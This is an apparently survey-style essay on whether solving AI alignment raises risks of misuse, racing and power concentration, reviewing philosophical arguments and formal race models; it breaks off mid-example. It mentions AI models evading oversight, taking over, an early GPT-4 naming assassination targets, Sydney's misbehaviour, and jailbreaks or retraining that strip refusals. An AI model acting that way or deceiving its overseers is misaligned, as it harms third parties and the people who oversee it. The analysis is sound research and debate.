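# Alignment success as a driver of AI misuse, racing and power concentration

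## What the argument claims

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people give it. Its best-known purpose is to prevent an unintended catastrophe in which a very capable system pursues some other goal and people can no longer stop it. A number of writers share that purpose but worry about what success would bring. An AI that reliably does what its operators want is a better tool for everyone, including terrorists, would-be dictators and governments at war. On this view, solving alignment moves the danger from machines to the people who command them, and may also remove a reason for caution. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed the two dangers separately in a January 2026 essay. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI* quotes the list, which has "autonomy risks" as one item and misuse,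 for destruction or for seizing power, as others.

A general planning a coup could use AI to work out which units can reach the capital in time, draft the orders, steer the drones and keep the telephone network down for six hours. An unreliable AI might drop a task halfway, or report that a brigade commander is loyal when nobody has checked. The general cannot rehearse the coup and cannot tell invented reports from true ones. If the plan has 30 steps that must all work, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the plan about 21% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete it 97% of the time. (Both per-step rates are made up, and a real plotter would build in backups, which would narrow the gap.) The general's intentions are the same in both cases, but the more reliable AI makes it easier to act on them without a large staff of officers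 and clerks, any of whom might refuse. Even dictators depend on such people today, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and AI loyal to one person would end that dependence.

### Terms

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operators want. Here, "alignment" on its own means only this, whatever the operators want.

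An aligned assistant can try hard and still fail through ignorance, so the general needs "controllable AI", meaning AI that is both aligned and reliable enough to build plans on. Disobedience is a failure of alignment. An invented troop report might also be a failure of alignment, or it might be incompetence, which ordinary engineering would fix. This is a weakness in the argument, since some of what makes AI useful to a plotter would arrive even without alignment research.

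Much also depends on whose goals the AI serves, its alignment target. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) takes the developer as the target, because companies limit what their chatbots will do for the public. It gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the early version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and gave names and reasons. That version was more dangerous than the finished product because it served its users more faithfully.

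Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to seriously harm others. Misuse resistance is an AI's tendency to refuse harmful or illegitimate orders, even from its operators. Refusing a user is easily confused with refusing the developer. A chatbot aligned to its developer refuses to help a user build a bomb because the developer wants it to, and better alignment makes that refusal more reliable. But if the developer gives the harmful order, an AI aligned only to the developer will carry it out. To refuse, it would need some commitment beyond alignment, and acting on that commitment would conflict with alignment.

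Power concentration means that a person or small group gains so much control over others that existing checks can no longer limit it. Racing means that competitors develop or deploy AI faster than they would jointly choose, because they fear falling behind. The essay *Alignment is not all you need* describes how responsible developers risk giving less careful ones the advantage if they slow down for safety.

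### Three effects that writers often run together

The enabling effect, illustrated by the general's story, is that controllable AI makes harmful plans feasible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that operators cannot carry out a plan with AI they do not control. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the AI serves. In their account, alignment makes the AI both more helpful to a malicious principal and less dangerous for that principal to use. A dictator, like everyone else, has reason to fear an AI prone to catastrophic accidents. *The alignment trap* extends the point from individuals to organisations. Repressive governments and exploitative companies have always had to work through people, which creates friction, and well-aligned AI could let them act as a single body.

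The behavioural effect arises because fear of unreliable AI restrains people who would otherwise build or use it, a restraint called the deployment brake. When the fear fades, people may deploy sooner, deploy in riskier places, and race harder. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is known as risk compensation. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for society to want it released. In an invented example, a company gains 10 from a release and loses 100 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole gains 20 and loses 1,000. The company will release once the chance of catastrophe drops below 10%, but society would prefer it to wait until the chance is below 2%. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 15% to 5% then leads the company to release a system it would otherwise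 have held back, at an expected net loss to society of 30. Further work that cuts the chance to 1% turns that loss into an expected gain of 10.

Accident risk is highest when alignment is half-finished, but alignment does more to enable misuse, racing and power concentration as it improves. Improving alignment faster would therefore address the accident risk but not these other risks.

Caution can also fade because people misjudge the risk. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was blatantly misaligned when it was released in 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have curbed its behaviour with existing methods, but that the world may have been better off because it did not, since the episode did little harm and alerted many people to a problem those methods might not solve in stronger systems. Wei Dai (2025) argues more generally in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*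 that if leaders delay deployment only over problems they can see and understand, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

The arithmetical effect occurs even if nobody changes their plans or becomes less cautious. Removing one cause of disaster makes the other causes a larger share of the risk that remains, much as a country that cures heart disease will record more deaths from cancer. So a forecast that most of the risk after alignment comes from people is not by itself evidence that alignment made people more dangerous.

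### The break-even point

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and, if the world avoids that, a 10% chance of a catastrophe that people direct. The total risk is 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%. Perfect alignment removes the first 20% and lowers the total to 10%, which makes the world 18 percentage points safer. The human-directed share of the risk, however, rises from under a third to all of it. The absolute chance of a human-directed catastrophe also rises, from 8% to 10%, because people now face that risk in futures where misaligned AI would have caused a catastrophe first.

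For alignment to bring no net gain, the human-directed risk would have to rise from 10% to 28%. In general, if *m* is the chance of misaligned catastrophe and *h* the chance of human-directed catastrophe once the world has avoided the first, the break-even value of *h* is *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*. The required rise is *m*(1 − *h*), so it depends heavily on how likely misaligned catastrophe was to begin with. With *h* at 10%:

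| Chance of misaligned catastrophe | Total risk before alignment, and break-even point | Factor by which human-directed risk must grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 1.18 |
| 20% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 55% | 5.5 |

Two people can agree on everything about coups and bioweapons and still disagree about whether alignment is a net benefit, because one of them thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched.

Whether alignment does net harm also depends on which futures the extra human-directed risk falls in. Alignment cannot worsen the 20% of futures in which misaligned AI would have caused a catastrophe, so long as all catastrophes count alike. Even if people caused a catastrophe in every one of those futures instead, the total would be 20% plus 8%, the same 28% as before. Net harm can therefore come only from the other 80%, where AI would not have caused a catastrophe on its own. Within that 80%, alignment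 research cannot enable human-directed harm in futures where AI would have been controllable without special effort. That leaves futures in which AI would have been too flawed for a coup or a war plan but not flawed enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, as in the example of the general with the invented troop reports. The argument depends heavily on how common these futures are, which makes evidence about ordinary, mediocre unreliability more relevant than it may look.

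The break-even point depends on how bad each kind of catastrophe is. If human-directed catastrophes are on average half as bad as an AI takeover, because people can recover from some of them, the break-even point rises from 28% to 48%. If they are twice as bad, for example because a cruel regime makes itself permanent, the break-even point falls to 18%.

The order of events can also change how much solving alignment reduces risk. One commenter on the essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* interprets a 15% estimate of catastrophe from misalignment as conditional on the world first surviving deliberate harm by people using weaker AI. If the chance of catastrophe from that earlier harm were 10%, solving alignment would reduce the overall risk of catastrophe by 13.5 percentage points instead of 15.

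### A weak, a middle and a strong claim

The weak claim is that alignment is not enough. The 10% left over in the example is enough to establish this, so the arithmetical effect can support the claim on its own. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) defends it for AI aligned in a wider sense, with human values or an agreed specification. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a small hacking group faces a target built on unfamiliar software. The AI explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some existing code, all of which its rules permit. It never attacks anything itself, but its help makes feasible an intrusion the group would otherwise have abandoned. Few people who work on alignment would deny the weak claim, and proving it again does little to support the stronger ones.

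The middle claim is that alignment makes some other risk larger, which requires a real enabling or behavioural effect of any size. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment increases the risk of censorship and manipulation, because the methods that stop a chatbot from giving bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold historical facts. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts their models must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is good evidence that a state has used alignment methods for censorship, but weaker evidence of how much censorship they added, since China already had keyword filters and blocked websites. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, and Guest and colleagues expect it to be highly beneficial overall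 if funders guard against the side effects. Both positions are compatible with the middle claim.

The strong claim is that alignment raises total risk, which in the example requires human-directed risk to rise above 28%. Nielsen comes closest to asserting this outright in *ASI existential risk* (2025), on the ground that alignment work speeds the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different route. Herd expects the first human-level systems to follow orders and then to spread, until some owner tells one to hide, improve itself and take over. If 20 owners each have a 0.5% chance a year of giving that order and succeeding, the cumulative risk passes 28% during the fourth year. These figures are again invented, and the result depends on the assumption that whoever strikes first usually wins. Several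 readers told Herd they doubted this assumption, and one of them accepted it for biotechnology but for almost nothing else.

### The main replies

Developers can build in misuse resistance along with alignment. For example, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces in part, counts an illegitimate seizure of power by people using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the worst catastrophes. Defenders will have controllable AI too, a reply that Nielsen includes in what he calls the best sceptical response, so the offence-defence balance (the cost of attacking compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing an attack) may not shift towards attackers. Human-directed disasters may be easier to recover from than a successful AI takeover, which might not offer the openings that arise when human rulers die, quarrel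 or face rivals. The deployment brake may also be too weak for its loss to matter. One of the readers who put this to Dai recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler".

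## Philosophical arguments that aligned AI raises misuse risk

Philosophers have asked whether alignment inherently raises the risk of misuse or does so only under certain conditions. Most write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, because whoever controls it would gain a great deal of power.

### Friederich: power that someone eventually abuses

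Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, makes an argument with four steps:

1. An aligned AGI tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is.
2. Because it is far more intelligent than any person, it makes its operators very powerful. Anyone with the only aligned AGI, or nearly the only one, might have more power than nuclear weapons or modern surveillance give anybody today.
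3. If the operators decide to abuse that power, the AGI itself puts up no resistance.
4. Sooner or later some operator will decide to. Power may corrupt people who began with good intentions, or worse people may replace them.

Friederich concludes that catastrophic abuse would almost certainly follow in time, perhaps ending in extinction or permanent dystopia.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Friederich supports this step with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between dangers that come with a change and dangers that last as long as a state of affairs does. Misaligned AGI is mainly a danger of the first kind, because the risk nearly vanishes once developers learn how to align AGI and do so, whereas the danger from aligned AGI lasts as long as the technology exists.

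However, a standing danger "almost certainly" ends in disaster only if the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per year given that none has happened yet, stays high. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophic abuse is 63% after a century and 95% after three. But if the rate starts at 1% and halves every ten years, as courts, inspectors and rival powers learn to cope, the chance that such abuse ever happens is only about 18%.

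Friederich gives reasons to expect this. Rival operators might deter one another, but nuclear deterrence relies on a clear line between using a weapon and not using it, and states could use AGI covertly and deniably. The law could reserve AGI for elected leaders and limit what they may do with it, but the AGI would still fully obey a leader who ignored those limits, like an army that puts personal loyalty above the constitution. A ban would be hard to define and enforce, and developers in other countries could carry on. These are sensible worries about institutions, but we cannot infer from them whether the hazard rate would be 1% or 0.01%, or how fast it would fall.

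Friederich proposes "symbiosis" as an alternative. Democracies would develop AGI as a project that spans generations and serves no particular person's interests. The systems would have some goals of their own, including a disposition to resist capture by power-seeking individuals. Some of their preferences might be odd by-products of their development, such as a liking for certain kinds of art. People would broadly accommodate the systems' goals and get help with science and welfare in return. Friederich compares the arrangement to a constitutional court and to universities, whose norms help protect research from powerful patrons.

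Someone who uses "alignment" broadly might call this AI aligned, but in the narrow sense it is deliberately unaligned. This creates two difficulties. First, building an AI that reliably resists capture would take considerable skill at shaping its goals, and a would-be dictator could use the same skill. Second, the AGI would have to tell a coup from a lawful correction, and if it mistook a correction for a coup, people would be unable to fix it. Friederich accepts that if misalignment is the larger danger, the part of the plan in which democracies try to reach AGI before other countries becomes very dangerous.

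### Why the dilemma is not a proof

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the worry as a dilemma. Misaligned AGI might seize control, since power is useful for almost any goal, while aligned AGI might let some people dominate the rest. They conclude that neither claim follows from the concepts alone.

A misaligned AI would not necessarily seek power. A goal with built-in limits, such as having fun tonight, gives an agent much less reason to take over the world than an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure. An AI driven by competing habits might also be less drawn to extreme plans than one with a single aim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that some misaligned AI could be comparatively harmless, but they still consider the takeover risk substantial because they expect strong incentives to build planners with open-ended goals.

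Their objection to the other half is that the risk of misuse depends on the alignment target. If an AI serves one group, that group can use it against everybody else. But if the target includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left for the AI to disregard, so alignment does not by definition bring misuse.

An AI with a universal target would escape misuse because nobody commands it, but such a target would be very hard to build. Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a blog post written in reply to Nielsen, points out that people's values conflict, so alignment with one faction could mean genocide for another. Even if everyone agreed on a measure of welfare, an AI that maximised it might hide any discovery that people could use for mass killing, and might deceive them to keep them from finding it themselves. People would be well cared for but no longer in control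 of their lives. Few companies or armies would want to buy such an AI, because they could not command it.

Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too imperfectly aligned to carry a plot through. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a very powerful AI might need to obey only once to cause a catastrophe. Imperfect alignment is a better safeguard against long plots than short ones. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 30-step coup about 21% of the time, but a three-step attack 86% of the time.

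Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned AI has goals that match its operators' current goals but do not change when theirs do, while a dynamically aligned AI's goals keep matching. If the general from the earlier example wants to take the capital in January but wants peace with the provinces by March, a statically aligned AI might go on fighting. Dynamic alignment makes longer and more intricate misuse possible, while static alignment can become misalignment as people's wishes change. Training a model to follow any instruction seems to produce dynamic alignment, and training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment. Current methods do some of both, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which matters more.

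### Users, designers and their tools

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the proof, but they find the trade-off more plausible when they look at actual techniques. Much depends on how much access a person has to the model. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can try to "jailbreak" it by finding a prompt that gets around its refusals. Retraining a model requires deeper access, and editing its internal workings requires deeper access still, which usually only the designers have. But anyone who steals a model's parameters has the same access as the designers, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

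In training from feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind those people prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI compares the answers, guided by written principles. Developers usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to an attacker, and that harmlessness only partly offsets this, since jailbreaks or a little further training can defeat it. A model without much training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be far less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

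In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken it. Designers can use this method to make a model more honest or less honest, and so can a government that coerces them. A well-chosen alignment target therefore offers limited protection. Even if a company aligns a model with everyone's interests, someone else might use the company's own methods to overwrite that alignment.

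Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile. They see no equally direct path from this research to misuse, because it does not determine what the behaviour is. They add that a perfectly robust model with bad goals would be impossible to redirect. A robust model with bad owners poses a similar problem, since its users could not override the owners' restrictions. Ball and Hackemann describe, but do not adopt, a libertarian view of jailbreaks as "freedom insurance", comparable to the private networks that people use to get round internet censorship. The same resistance to jailbreaks that stops a chatbot from giving instructions for making a virus could also stop it from contradicting the official version of a massacre.

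These arguments make it plausible that some alignment techniques raise misuse risk, which is all Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim. The trade-off need not apply to every safety policy. They expect outside risk assessments before release, liability for harm, identity checks on customers and slower AI races to reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, or at least to reduce one without increasing the other.

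### Would an AI that refuses escape the dilemma?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that a superhuman agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed, but they doubt that developers would build one. Customers want an assistant that does as they ask, and a half-successful attempt to build in this resistance could produce an AI that is controllable enough for a serious plot but still easy to talk out of its refusals.

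Some safety research aims to make AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people, including changes to its goals. Corrigibility lets developers repair an AI that has learned the wrong goal, but it is just as useful to a coup leader who gains control of the AI. An AI that resists such changes is harder to hijack but also harder to repair. Neither kind of AI is safe in every case unless something, inside the AI or outside it, can distinguish legitimate overseers from usurpers.

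Anthropic has tried to combine the two. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage of the company's constitution that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", which extends misuse resistance to the developer. Anthropic concedes in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

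Making models resist misuse may also bring back some misalignment risk. According to one comment on *Claude's new constitution*, an online discussion of the document, some people would prefer models that simply obey orders, because they fear that an AI with long-term goals could decide it must subvert human oversight for the greater good.

Another concern is who decides what the AI refuses. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the constitution does not say who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change. An article in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model. An insider who wanted Claude's help with a power grab could first retrain it to comply.

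How hard it would be to remove a model's refusals depends on how developers added them. Ball and Hackemann compare three methods. Filtering the original training data takes enormous computing power and expertise, but it changes what the model knows. Retraining a finished model takes moderate resources, and its effects are easier to undo. Rewriting the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation takes almost no resources and works at once, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged. Deeply embedded refusals would help by slowing a plotter down and might force him to recruit accomplices, but they would also make a censor's refusals harder to remove.

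Misuse resistance therefore escapes the dilemma in principle, because an AI can avoid seizing power and also refuse to help others seize it. But this protection depends on the people who decide what the AI refuses, and on whatever stops them or their successors from quietly changing those rules.

### Nielsen: the power matters more than who holds it

In April 2025 Nielsen argued that the debate about AI risk puts too much emphasis on control. A superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would be dangerous because of the power it confers, whether people or machines wielded it. Deep understanding of nature produces helpful and harmful knowledge together. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Nielsen's main fear is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nobody knows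 whether such a recipe exists, but if one does, superintelligence could find it much sooner than people would.

An aligned system might refuse to share the recipe, but Nielsen expects other people to build systems that would share it. As evidence, he cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic viruses. Nielsen also thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because "understand reality" is a clear goal for an AI, whereas guardrails depend on social agreements that keep shifting.

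"Alignment" here has come closer to meaning misuse resistance, since an AI that designs a virus for a cultist is aligned with that user in the sense of doing what the user wants. Friederich worries that AI will be too obedient, while Nielsen worries that its refusals will be too easy to remove. Third parties are exposed to both problems. Obedience will spread because every buyer wants it, but buyers may not care about the third parties whom refusals mostly protect.

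Nielsen also argues that alignment is "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because consumers, governments and the press prefer well-behaved products, and the revenue from better products speeds up development. The market does not pay for safety measures that nobody can sell, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript replying to critics. When some asked whether he wanted unaligned superintelligence running loose, he answered that they were confusing control over AI with safety from it. In his analogy, a swimmer with weak arms may need to strengthen them, but will swim badly if they train nothing else. Others said he was simply talking about misuse. He replied that this was literally true but missed the point, because how people tackle misalignment strongly affects misuse.

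The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a harder objection: if a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, the outcome depends entirely on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that the market would still supply plenty of it. He also thinks that alignment work has probably sped up progress towards a dominant superintelligence while making one less likely to emerge, and he calls the issue complicated. His reply does not fully answer Byrnes, because companies that pay for polite and dependable chatbots may not pay for whatever it would take to align a system that nobody could later correct.

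Two of Nielsen's claims are also in tension. If companies would fund alignment work anyway, a researcher's choice to accept or turn down the job hardly changes how fast those companies move. This supports Nielsen's advice to work on governance and defence instead, but it weakens his accusation that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely. He calls that statement very strong and hopes it is wrong. The accusation applies best to researchers who invented something the market would not have produced for years.

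Nielsen gives fire as an example of how cheap actions can do vast damage. One person can start a fire for nothing, yet the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. A country can therefore live with a cheap means of destruction, though at great expense. But societies have had millennia to develop defences against fire, and they might not have that much time with superintelligence.

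### Ngo: drop the distinction

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo goes further than Nielsen and proposes to stop sorting risks into misuse and misalignment. When AI was a tool, people misused it by doing something harmful with it, whereas a person misuses an AI agent by telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that instruction, events look much as they would if the agent had chosen the goal itself.

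Ngo thinks the technical work on misalignment and misuse overlaps as well. A company that monitors its models for bad behaviour can use much of the same tooling to monitor its users. Finding out whether a model is secretly waiting to change its behaviour resembles finding out whether somebody has planted a hidden trigger in it. A message from one AI that makes another misbehave is similar to a jailbreak.

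Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more for policy than whether a person or an AI is in charge. If terrorists are the likely makers of bioweapons, that is a reason not to release powerful open-weight models. If states are, open release might be better, since states will have strong AI regardless and defenders could use the released models. He suggests the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever leads it.

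Some cases begin as misuse and end as an AI takeover. Friederich imagines a dictator who hands more and more decisions to an obedient AGI to stay in power, until the AGI is effectively in charge.

But to judge how alignment research affects total risk, one has to know whether a human or an AI leads the coalition. Although a human plotter with an obedient AI and a scheming AI with obedient human helpers may look alike to the police, better alignment strengthens the plotter and makes the scheming AI less likely to exist. Ngo's proposal is useful for designing monitoring and enforcement, where the same measures can catch both, but it obscures the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are trying to measure.

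### Does the argument prove too much?

*Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum, 2024) applies the argument to language agents, which are AIs built around a language model that keep their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed such agents as a safer kind of AI, because people can state goals in plain language and read the agent's plans. Yum replies that if the design makes it easier to align AI with human intentions, it also makes it easier to align AI with harmful ones. Yum concludes that the design makes harmful AI more likely and probably does more harm than good.

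Almost any useful technology makes some harms more likely. Literacy and roads, for example, make it easier for people to carry out their intentions, some of which are harmful, yet few people conclude that the world would be better without them. Establishing that aligned AI would do more harm than good therefore takes more than showing that it makes some harms more likely.

Friederich, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, could fairly answer that AGI differs from roads in scale, since no road lets one group dominate everyone else. But that scale comes from the AI's capabilities, and alignment adds the ability to direct them. We should therefore compare a powerful AI that obeys with an equally powerful one that does not, and the second is not safe either. Similarly, a driver can use a car with good steering to run someone over, but loosening the steering would be a poor way to protect pedestrians.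 The car comparison fails if nobody would dare to drive with loose steering, which is why the deployment brake matters so much to the argument.

Yum offers three reasons to expect net harm: an engineered pandemic could be irreversible, criminals do not wait for regulators' approval, and it is easier to cause damage than to sustain benefits. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini objects that only the difference alignment makes should count, and that many harms on Yum's list, such as wider surveillance, depend on advances that will arrive whether or not anyone solves alignment. Kirk-Giannini adds that the list leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, which language agents were supposed to prevent. Yum does say that misaligned AI often errs harmlessly, and cites a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini responds that people who fear misalignment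 are thinking of advanced agents that do the wrong thing competently.

This criticism doesn't defeat one of Yum's points, because that point is about a difference alignment itself would make. An organisation that wanted an AI to help it build a bioweapon might hesitate for fear of errors. If it could read the AI's plans, it would feel safer, perhaps wrongly, and might go ahead. A plot based on false confidence is more likely to fail, but a failed attempt with a pathogen can still kill people.

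Philosophical arguments can establish that alignment can lead to misuse, and under which conditions, but not how much it raises the risk. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of misaligned catastrophe, alignment was worthwhile unless it raised the human-directed risk from 10% to 28% or more. The claims that Friederich, Yum, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make about the nature of alignment are compatible with a rise to 11%, which would leave the world 17 percentage points safer, and with a rise to 40%, which would leave it 12 points worse off.

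## Formal models of safety and racing

Economists and political scientists have modelled AI developers as competitors who each choose how much danger to accept. The modellers invent most of their numbers, so the results cannot be used to estimate the size of any real risk. They do show when a safer technology would lead people to behave more dangerously, and whether the change in behaviour could outweigh the safety gained. Most of these papers solve for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

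### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

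A team gets 1 if it wins with a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces it to zero, because winning no longer matters enough to justify cutting precautions. If the two teams have the original level of enmity but learn each other's capabilities before they choose, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

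Armstrong and colleagues did not model alignment research directly. The nearest equivalent in their model is a rise in *μ*. When *μ* is high, a team gains little by skipping precautions. Alignment methods that barely reduced speed or performance would raise *μ*. A higher *μ* never increases the risk, and doubling it cuts the two hostile teams' chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But this result follows partly from the assumption that chance sets each team's capability, so no team can use better safety methods to build a more powerful and more dangerous AI.

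### Using safety to buy performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe gave developers that option in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it with a puzzle. A breakthrough makes many AI systems cheap to align and every company learns how to use it, but some years later the systems they deploy are just as risky as before.

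The explanation is risk compensation. People who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets may take somewhat more risk, which usually offsets only part of the safety gain. AI companies also have rivals to beat, which gives them a stronger reason to take more risk when safety improves.

Suppose a company can build an ordinary system with a 10% risk of disaster or a high-performance system with a 20% risk. Both companies in a market consider 20% too dangerous and build the ordinary system. A breakthrough then halves both risks, to 5% and 10%. If both companies kept the ordinary system, the risk would fall to 5%. But the high-performance system now carries only the 10% risk that they accepted before, and a company that refuses to build it will lose customers to one that does. Both switch, and the risk stays at 10%. (These figures are invented, but the pattern is the one in the model.)

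The outcome is different if the companies were reckless to begin with and were already building the high-performance system at a 20% risk. If nobody could build anything more powerful at a reasonable cost, the breakthrough would cut the risk to 10%, because the companies could not use the added safety to gain more performance. Safety improvements therefore always help when companies are at their performance limit. Small improvements are least reliable when companies are fairly cautious, and only an improvement large enough to bring cautious companies to that limit is certain to reduce the risk.

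In this model, the breakthrough can raise total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. It is less confident about the performance limit, since a safety improvement might encourage researchers to develop technologies that extend it. That seems a serious qualification for AI, where the limit moves every few months and some alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, have also made the products more useful.

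*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the "safety tax", the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one. Developers in the model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Suppose performance research and safety research have the same diminishing returns. If doubling a system's performance more than halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, for the same spending on safety, then cheaper computing makes the world more dangerous. If doubling performance cuts the odds by less than half, cheaper computing makes the world safer, because developers' extra spending on safety more than offsets the effect of higher performance. The kind of alignment progress therefore matters as well as the amount, since research that moved AI from the first case to the second would make cheaper computing reduce the danger instead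 of increasing it.

### How a lower chance of doom can undo an agreement

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when two rivals could agree not to build superintelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, so a promise to pause is unreliable without enforcement. In a stag hunt, each side would rather pause if it is confident that the other will too. People discussing nuclear weapons have used the prisoner's dilemma to describe building them and the stag hunt to describe using them.

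The AI race can resemble different games depending on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a side gains 1 by winning the race and loses 9 in a catastrophe, and that only the winner's AI can cause one. A side that builds while the other pauses gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, and loses on average if it is higher. Alignment research that cut the chance from 15% to 5% would therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides had agreed to pause, both would now have a reason to break the agreement, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from zero to 5%. The research would reduce the danger if both sides had been building all along, since they would already have faced a 15% chance.

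The crossing point depends on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the game remains a stag hunt until the chance of doom falls below 1%, so most plausible improvements in alignment would leave the agreement intact. The model is also crude because it treats the race as a single all-or-nothing decision, whereas companies can speed up, slow down and watch one another.

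### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. The paper was prompted by calls to slow down from leaders of American AI companies in September 2026. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means advancing at full speed. Pacing, for two firms level with each other at the threshold, means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

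An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Each unit of a firm's capability raises its profits by about 10% (*a* = 0.10), and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by about 6% (*b* = 0.06). The firms discount future profits at 5% per period (*r* = 0.05), and the threshold rises at half their maximum speed (*g* = 0.5). The hazard rate is a constant, *h*, whenever the leader is above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold, earning 1 per period.

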